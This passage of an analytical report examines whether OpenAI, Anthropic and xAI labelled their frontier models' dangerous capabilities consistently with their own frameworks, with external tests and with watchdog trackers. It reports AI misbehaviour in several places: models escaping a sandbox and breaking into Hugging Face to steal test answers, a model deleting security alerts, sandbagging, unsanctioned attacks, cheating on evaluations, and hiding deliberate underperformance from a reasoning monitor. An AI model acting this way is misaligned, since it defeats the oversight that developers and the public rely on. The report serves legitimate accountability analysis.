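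That margin is thin, but some model will always fall close to a cut-off, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of the more burdensome label, though its framework would have let it commission more research first. OpenAI does well on this half of the check. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised it for treating a model as High when it could not show otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed slightly more than the evidence supported when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

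### The disputed safeguard

The framework's main table lists the risk that each threshold creates and the safeguards it requires. For High capability in cybersecurity, those safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". In the card, OpenAI described extensive protections against misuse, including refusal training, live monitoring of conversations and identity checks, but it did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It had monitored its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing it afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

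OpenAI explained in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards when used internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

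The condition's language predates February. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column of the April 2025 framework, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards column has no such condition.

Other parts of the framework offer some support to each side. In a separate table of capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, the entry for long-range autonomy lists a misalignment safeguards report as the potential response when a model is also High in any tracked area. This suggests that OpenAI had the combination in mind. But cybersecurity is the only area whose own High entry requires misalignment safeguards. If only autonomous models needed them, the research table would already cover this, and the cybersecurity entry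 would add little.

An appendix makes the ambiguity less important than either side suggested. It lists several claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by proving what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex. The appendix describes the proof needed as evaluations of long-range autonomy showing that the model cannot act on its own in the way the threat model describes.

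OpenAI did not have those evaluations. It admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and that it "had to lean on" proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The dispute then depends on who should bear the burden of proof, and OpenAI assigned that burden differently for different questions about the same model.

| Question about GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI's conclusion |
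|---|---|---|
| Is it High in cybersecurity? | It passed all three tests, but they cannot prove High capability | Treated as High |
| Does it have long-range autonomy? | Proxy tests and staff judgement, with no robust evaluation | Treated as lacking it |
| Is it High in AI self-improvement? | Two internal tests with no gain over its predecessor | Ruled out |

OpenAI can defend the difference. Long-range autonomy is a research category with no High level, and the framework does not commit OpenAI to assuming that a model has this capability when OpenAI is unsure. The definition is also demanding, since it includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

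Still, much of the evidence in the card suggests growing autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. In one scenario that required it to evade detection, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collected security alerts, and deleted them. The model had been told to attack a simulated network, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but the missing safeguard is important because of this ability to disable monitoring. Mowshowitz noted that the score on TerminalBench 2.0 rose from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 77.3% for this model. OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as long-range autonomy, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

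OpenAI's reading also shifts the incentive to understate from the cyber label to the finding on autonomy. If High cyber capability alone does not require misalignment safeguards, a developer can declare that capability and still avoid the safeguards by finding that the model is not autonomous enough to need them. That finding has no published threshold or robust test, so it is much easier to get wrong, or to slant, than the cyber label.

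### The allegation under California's law

OpenAI wrote its own framework, but California's SB 53 requires the company to follow it and bans misleading statements about compliance. A mismatch between a model's label and its safeguards can therefore break the law. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law in this case, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

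The group argued that the High label required safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the proxy tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this conclusion. The critics were questioning the judgement of these same experts, so their agreement gives an outsider little extra evidence.

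Several people who read the framework rejected the claim that it was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, also counts Adler among those who concluded that the language was clear.

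Mowshowitz agreed with them and argued that OpenAI would be in violation even on its own reading, because a company that cannot rule out a dangerous level of autonomy has to assume it. That is a sensible safety rule, and OpenAI had just followed it for cybersecurity, but it is weaker as a reading of the text, which does not state that rule for autonomy. He also saw a problem with the law, which in this case would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. He put the possible fines in the millions and thought that avoiding them would not justify delaying a release by a day.

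The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny them. An outsider can't tell from this whether the office was investigating, since it would give the same answer either way.

The note in the system card also complicates version comparison and the application of SB 53's rule on material modifications. OpenAI may only have explained what it had always meant, in which case it modified nothing. But if it narrowed a promise, it did so in a document about one model and left the framework's text unchanged, so someone comparing successive versions of the framework would have missed it.

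### The same rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

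Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met OpenAI's threshold for Critical on "a plain reading", because they had worked on their own over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. He also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because one route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach met that standard. OpenAI might say that a model must also show it can take control of the core of an operating system.

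The second route to Critical, through novel attacks on hardened targets, fits the incident better. It allows a human to supply a high-level goal, and nobody had even given these models the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But the framework does not define "novel" or "hardened", so OpenAI could also dispute that this route applies. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the label and promised a technical report instead. It made its first Critical designation in September, for Astra, so it had not applied the label to the models involved in the July incident.

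The breach also weakened OpenAI's defence from February, because it was hard to describe models that had reportedly operated independently for days as lacking long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. By August OpenAI was monitoring every agentic use of Astra, including in training and evaluation, with a system that reads the model's reasoning and triggers a security response to interrupt risky activity. This monitoring is much closer to what the framework describes than February's after-the-fact review.

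In an interview that Mowshowitz quoted, Altman said that month that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". This evidence shows that OpenAI had little time left to build the safeguard, and that it had been able to wait because of how it read the rule. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous or misaligned in February, since that was an older and weaker model.

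### Ruling out the automation of AI research

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI also ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, based on two tests. Under the framework, a model is High in this category if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. In one test, the model had to reproduce real changes to OpenAI's internal code, and it performed about as well as its predecessor. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor.

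OpenAI's conclusion that the model falls below the threshold follows from the test results, but the tests score separate tasks, while the threshold concerns a model's effect on a whole research staff. At the launch, OpenAI said that early versions had helped to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment, and Altman said it had been "amazing to watch" how much faster the team shipped the model by using it. Enthusiasm at a launch is poor evidence of a capability, and some help with debugging is well short of an engineer for every researcher. Comparing researchers' output with and without the model would test the threshold more directly, as would asking the researchers, though people who want a release to go ahead are not neutral judges.

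Mowshowitz was suspicious of the lower score because the model seemed clearly better than its predecessor in other respects. He raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, had reported that the model sometimes sandbagged on science questions and occasionally reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In its framework, OpenAI suggests responding to sandbagging with better elicitation or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. It described neither step for the two research tests. The lower score may still be due to chance, which can easily produce a small drop on a test of 20 problems.

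Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day and ruled out that the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Its policy at the time still called for designating a model when there was doubt, and Anthropic admitted to some doubt.

Whether this label matches the rule depends on how much doubt the rule allowed. A difficult and partly subjective rule-out can still be correct. But the default towards designation has little effect if the developer can use its own judgement to decide that there isn't enough doubt. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, publicly criticised the decision as improvised. Mowshowitz thought this was fair and also quoted Calvin's retort that the criticism applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's finding on autonomy.

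That day, OpenAI declared its label but left out one of the safeguards, while Anthropic withheld its label but published its sabotage report anyway. Someone who counted only designations would have called OpenAI the more cautious company, although Anthropic had done more of the work on misalignment.

Nobody can repeat this check in the same form on Anthropic's later models, because Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the default in version 3.0 of its policy, 19 days after the release. A later rule-out can match the rule more easily because the rule requires less.

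### A borderline weapons rule-out

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This seems at first to contradict Anthropic's statement that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Both statements can be true, because a model could greatly speed up a capable team's work on known weapons without being able to help the team create new ones. To dispute the rule-out, an outsider would need evidence that the model can help create new weapons, and a high score on general laboratory questions would not be enough.

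Anthropic had only just reworded this threshold, so an outsider should test the rule-out against both the old and the new text in the redline. If the model falls short of both versions, the revision did not affect the label. If it would have crossed only the old threshold, the revision let Anthropic avoid a designation, and the timing would deserve the same scrutiny as the May 2025 security change.

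### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical rule should be the easiest kind to check. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK. This benchmark tests whether models contradict what they believe when pressured to lie. The limit is a deployment criterion based on behavior, not a capability threshold, so exceeding it does not lead to a dangerous-capability label. Evading it would not strictly be designation avoidance, but the same comparison of rule, test result and deployment decision applies.

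One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that takes actions than in one that only talks. An exemption for coding tools might still be reasonable, since MASK was not designed around programming. But it would be convincing only if xAI had decided on it before seeing the score, and a company that wants to be believed should put the exemption in its framework.

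xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the threshold. Since the limit applies to lying, the description makes sense only if 49% is the rate of dishonesty. A model that was honest 49% of the time could have lied in as many as 51% of cases and exceeded the limit. The word "honesty" is therefore almost certainly a slip.

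A score one point under a limit invites suspicion, but it is weak evidence of anything. Suppose that the test has 1,000 independent questions. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The 49% result is within one standard error of the 50% limit, so it is not enough to establish that the model's true rate is below 50%. The 71.9% result is about 14 standard errors above the limit, too far for chance to explain.

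A developer could also exploit this noise by repeating the test and publishing a score below the limit. If a model's true rate were 51%, a single run would have about a 26% chance of coming out below 50%. With five independent runs, the chance of at least one such score would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. An outsider who sees only the published score does not know how many times the developer ran the test. There is no evidence that xAI did this, and an honest developer could easily get a score just under the limit. If a company trains a model to lie less until it meets the limit and then releases it, the score will tend to fall there, and the company will have followed the rule. A long series of models that all scored between 48% and 50% would be more suspicious, particularly if outside testers got higher figures.

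xAI's June 2026 framework no longer has the numerical limit. Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Its later models can't exceed the old limit, whatever they score.

### Which developers fail the check

Most labels will pass a consistency check because the rules are loose. OpenAI's framework doesn't require it to declare a threshold crossed at any particular score, so hardly any combination of scores and label could contradict the framework. Words such as "significantly", "large-scale" and "hardened" also make contradictions unlikely. Passing the check is therefore only slight evidence that a label is right, and failing it is more informative.

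Outsiders can also check only the results that developers publish. OpenAI's public account of its cyber safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to omit them, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI also left out anything inconvenient.

The check is also hardest on the developers that disclose the most. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's 33-page card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the 212 pages that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, plus about 50 more on sabotage. A longer card gives critics more statements to compare with the developer's rules. The Midas Project could make its case against OpenAI because the company had written a specific requirement and then publicly acknowledged that its monitoring would not have met it. If a company with a vaguer framework and a shorter card had released the same model with the same safeguards,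 no outsider would have found a contradiction.

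## Do external and government evaluations agree with developers' labels?

A label can follow the developer's own rules and results and still be wrong if the tests behind it were weak. External evaluations provide measurements that the developer did not make. But outside testers usually report scores on their own tests, not whether a model is High or Critical. Someone has to infer whether those scores mean the model meets the developer's threshold, and many apparent disagreements come from that inference.

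### What makes a comparison fair

The developer and outside testers should test the same version of the model. Outside testers often get an early copy, and the developer may keep training the model afterwards. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The use of a pre-release version could matter to the label if the two versions differed in ability. Stricter safeguards affect how dangerous the public product is, but not the label, because a capability threshold describes what a model can do, and a filter placed around the model doesn't change that.

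For the same reason, testers have to stop refusals from looking like inability. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, handled refusals differently when they tested GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's virology questions. If *c* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *r* is the share it refuses, then:

plain score = c

OpenAI's adjusted score = c + r

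SecureBio's score = c ÷ (1 − r)

OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound, while SecureBio excludes refused questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an unadjusted score of 55.78% and an adjusted score of 63.11%, so the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does, would give OpenAI a score of 0.5578 ÷ 0.9267, or about 60%. SecureBio's own result was 57.8%, and a difference of that size on 322 questions could be due to chance.

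All of these scores are far above 31%, the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, so the choice of formula makes no difference here. The formula does matter on another OpenAI biology test, which has 60 questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. Astra's plain score on that test was 63.33%, well below the indicative threshold of 80%, but its adjusted score was 90%. An outsider who compared one side's plain score with the other side's adjusted score could wrongly conclude that the two sides disagree.

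Elicitation has to be comparable too. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use changes both its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

The two sides also have to measure the same capability, and using a test with the same name doesn't guarantee that they do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Virology Capabilities Test results for only 107 text questions from a 279-question version, while OpenAI used 322 questions, some with images.

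To compare an external evaluation with a developer's label, someone has to state in advance which score corresponds to the developer's threshold. OpenAI does this for the virology questions. SecureBio had 36 virologists take the test, and they averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Most external tests have no such conversion, and the virology test is only one of four that OpenAI uses to judge High capability in biology.

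When these conditions hold, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Outside tester finds the capability | Outside tester does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer declares it | The label is probably right | The developer was cautious, or the outsider tested less thoroughly |
| Developer rules it out | Avoidance, weak internal testing, or an external test that is easier than the threshold | The rule-out is probably right, unless both sides tested weakly |

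A disagreement between an outside tester and a developer suggests designation avoidance only when the developer has ruled out that its model reaches a threshold and the tester finds that it does. A poor conversion between the external score and the threshold can produce the same disagreement, so an outsider should check the conversion first.

### GPT-6 Astra: the label and the outside tests

OpenAI based its Critical designation for Astra largely on work by its own experts. They gave the model a goal and left it to attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first successful attack on the browser came after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours.

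Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got a more mixed result before the release. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven most difficult challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

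That is hard to reconcile with the label, because both routes to Critical require success against hardened systems. Irregular's word "fully" may set a higher bar than OpenAI's definition, or OpenAI may have elicited more capability from the model by letting it run longer with up to 64 helper agents. Either way, OpenAI claimed more capability than Irregular found, which is the opposite of designation avoidance. OpenAI also reported Irregular's negative finding in its own system card.

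AISI later ran a test that is much closer to the definition of Critical. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models got an objective and no hints. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while infrastructure problems cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

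AISI's test matches most of OpenAI's second criterion for Critical, which concerns novel attacks on hardened targets. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The Romanian news site treats this as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

The network may not have been well hardened. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats: nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, he also thought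 the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is stronger evidence for OpenAI's labels than the Astra models' success. OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical, and Sol failed on the AISI network where the Astra models succeeded. Outsiders can make this comparison without knowing exactly how hardened the network was, because all three models faced the same one. The result also modestly supports OpenAI against critics who thought its models had reached Critical in July. However, Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget, and the July breach also involved a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

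The developer's designation came three months before AISI's confirmation and was ahead of AISI's expectations. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### A disagreement about behaviour

AISI had published an earlier report on pre-release Astra on September 28, in the same month as the designation. AISI was testing whether the model would attack targets without permission, so the report doesn't confirm the label. With the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

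This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September 1 description of Astra as its most aligned model to date and far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness, and a weaker model that tried equally often would complete fewer. The settings also differed, and AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But OpenAI's label requires safeguards against misalignment, and a developer's belief that its model stays within bounds affects how much it relies on those safeguards. An outsider who checked only whether AISI agreed with "Critical" would miss the more important disagreement, which is about whether the model stays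 within bounds. OpenAI also monitors the model, so it did not rely on alignment alone.

### o3 and the virology test

The best-known external score that seems to contradict a developer's rule-out dates from April 2025, when Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, roughly twice the expert virologists' average, and beat 94% of them on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI released o3 the same month and kept it below High in biology, though it warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it applied the High label to ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

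o3 would have passed this test by almost 13 points under the 31% threshold that OpenAI now uses. However, this comparison applies a threshold from a 2026 system card to a 2025 decision, and even today one test out of four would not decide the label. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High even though it scores below strong human experts on a test of fixing published laboratory protocols (45.37% after adjusting for refusals, against an indicative threshold of 54%).

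The larger problem is that the test measures knowledge, while OpenAI's threshold concerns meaningful help to a novice. Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker selects the true statements about it from a list. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately enough to get useful advice, recognise whether the advice is good, and carry it out by hand. If nine in ten novices fail at one manual step, no more than 10% will finish, however good the advice is. The percentages also understate the experts' ability, because a response gets credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

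But OpenAI can't dismiss the test on these grounds, because it writes that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are probably one of the main obstacles for a novice, and the questions cover both. By that reasoning, o3's score was meaningful evidence against the rule-out, and OpenAI could have made a precautionary designation in April instead of July. However, three months is a short delay, and OpenAI had publicly said that the threshold was near. The delay is compatible with avoidance, but it isn't much more likely under avoidance than under ordinary uncertainty.

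### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the disputed step directly in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core of the work, the trial's primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

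Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The trial therefore did not show that AI helped, but the result is also consistent with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

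The trial makes OpenAI's decision to rule out High for o3 look more reasonable than the virology scores did. By the same logic, it gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT agent, from the same summer, was High. That doesn't make the designation a mistake, because OpenAI didn't claim to have proof when it made it.

External sources disagree on this question. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, presented as a headline finding that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. This finding and the trial's result can both be right, since AI might help some people with some tasks without noticeably raising the share who finish a long and difficult sequence of tasks. But a critic who cited only the government's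 finding and a company that cited only the trial would reach opposite conclusions about the same generation of models.

None of this settles the question for current models, which are much stronger. OpenAI says in the Astra card that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that the model should count as High in biology. If OpenAI withdrew the label because of those studies, it would look like avoidance to anyone who had not read them.

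### When the outside tester is unsure

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and cautioned that its figures were not robust. In May, it had said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its test was nearing the limit of what it could measure as the models became more worrying.

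Even a precise figure would not have shown whether the model met OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. That threshold concerns the effect on a whole research staff, and OpenAI has not published a way to relate hours of software work to it. METR's assessment therefore neither contradicts nor supports ruling out High. An uncertain external result is weak evidence both for and against a developer's label, though outsiders sometimes give it more weight than the developer's own result when it is alarming.

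### A capability without a threshold

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, completing the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The two models also had close scores on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI added that recent models could complete longer cyber tasks alone than its earlier trend had predicted.

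Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to declare because it had dropped its entry for cyber operations in February, in version 3.0 of its policy. So the absence of a cyber designation for Mythos Preview is not evidence that Anthropic withheld one. Comparing the two companies' cyber labels would be misleading, since their models scored within three points of each other on the government's tests.

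Anthropic gained little by removing the entry, because the entry had not committed it to any fixed safeguards. The timing still raises a question, since the removal came two months before AISI's results.

Even under OpenAI's thresholds, the April result alone would not have decided the label, because OpenAI's definition of High refers to automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and AISI describes this network as weakly defended. The result would have been a good reason to test further, as AISI did by building harder networks.

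### What US government tests cover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, but less of its work bears directly on labels. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year.

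The most detailed result in that account is that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and built an attack that worked about half the time. This shows that government testers can find problems that a developer missed. But the test measured how easily someone could hijack the product, so it cannot confirm or contradict ChatGPT agent's High label in biology.

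Governments have also tested models from developers that do not appear to make designations. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it was less capable than the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI separately found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

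These tests can't reveal designation avoidance, because a company with no thresholds has no label to withhold, but they are still useful for judging other companies. If OpenAI ever used its clause about rivals to adjust its safeguards because of Kimi K3 or V4-Pro, outsiders would need an evaluation that OpenAI hadn't made itself to check the claim. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which suggests that the question will come up, though AISI warned that the estimate might not hold after more recent jumps in capability.

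### What outside testers depend on

OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, and a developer decides which version of an unreleased model an outsider gets, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. AISI also examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete the multi-step tests. On long cyber runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. OpenAI published these limitations in the system card, so readers can allow for them. A developer that wanted a reassuring external result could get one, without anyone lying, by offering a short test on an early version.

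Some external results reach the public mainly through the developer. SecureBio's findings on Astra appear in OpenAI's card alongside OpenAI's own. Irregular published its results separately, and its page gives the same totals as the card and the same statement about fully hardened targets. Comparing the two is a quick, useful way to check whether a developer has summarised a tester's results fairly. But outsiders can do this only if the tester is allowed to publish, and they can't check an unflattering result that appears nowhere. If a tester stops appearing in a developer's cards, that may be a clue to such a result, but testers also drop out for reasons of time and money.

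External tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI thinks the Astra models' true abilities probably exceed its December results, because better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could all have improved those results. Undetected cheating can have the opposite effect and make a model look more capable than it is. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

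A model that deliberately underperforms could mislead the developer and an outside tester in the same way. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. An outside tester with less time and less access to the model's reasoning would be even less likely to catch one, so when the developer and the tester both rule out a dangerous capability, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two independent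 measurements would normally be.

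## Who tracks the record, and how reliable are the trackers?

Outsiders can compare versions, dates and labels only if someone saved the old text and noticed when it changed. Developers do some of this themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, for instance, lists the four versions of its framework with their dates. But a company has little reason to point out a sentence it has quietly deleted, so a few watchdog groups and researchers do much of the tracking.

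These trackers do three jobs that people often confuse. Logging means recording a dated event, such as a reworded threshold or a model released without a card. Grading means scoring a company or its documents against a list of good practices. Alleging a breach means arguing that a company broke a particular promise. Only logging directly produces evidence of designation avoidance, because the evidence lies in what a company did and when. A low grade may mean only that the company published a short document. An allegation adds an interpretation to a logged event, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the log is accurate.

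| Tracker | What it examines | What it publishes | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower (the Midas Project) | Changes to company policies, and conduct under them | Entries with analysis | Logging and alleging |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (the Midas Project) | How sixteen companies followed up one promise | Letter grades | Grading |
| METR's policy list | Published frameworks | Links to current and past versions | Logging |
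| METR's *Common Elements* reports | The contents of twelve frameworks | Descriptions and quotations | Describing, without grades |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety practices and documents | Scores and blog posts | All three |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Nine companies' policies, research and disclosures | Letter grades | Grading |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of twelve frameworks | Percentage scores with reasons | Grading |
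| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What developers disclose about their models | Scores | Grading |

### Logging

The Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower. According to Gallagher, it tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Readers can check a reported change by comparing two versions of the policy, but to accept a reported violation they also have to accept the group's interpretation of what the company promised.

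METR mostly avoids such judgements. Its *Published company policies* links to all nine versions of Anthropic's policy, with a notice that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. An earlier edition of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named seven companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. One of them, NVIDIA, has since published one.

In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none, so they have no designation to avoid, however dangerous their models might become.

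AI Lab Watch, a project run by Zach Stein-Perlman, has scored companies' safety practices and published close readings of their documents. Its posts on xAI date from late summer 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still updates the scores.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* contains a good example of logging. In the first version of its model card for Grok 4, xAI named AISI as an outside tester. On August 21 or 22, xAI removed the name and a paragraph summarising AISI's findings, but left the card's "last updated" date at August 20. xAI kept the claim that third-party testing put Grok 4's cyber abilities below those of a human professional, so readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

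Stein-Perlman called the edit somewhat suspicious, said he did not know what had happened, and reproduced the deleted paragraph. Readers can therefore see that xAI had described AISI as largely confirming its own findings. The deletion made the cyber claim harder to check, but it did not hide a disagreement.

The same post records a change that comes closer to designation avoidance. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included example thresholds for dangerous-capability tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July, then published a final framework in August without those thresholds. Grok 4 scored well above the draft's thresholds on the cyber tests.

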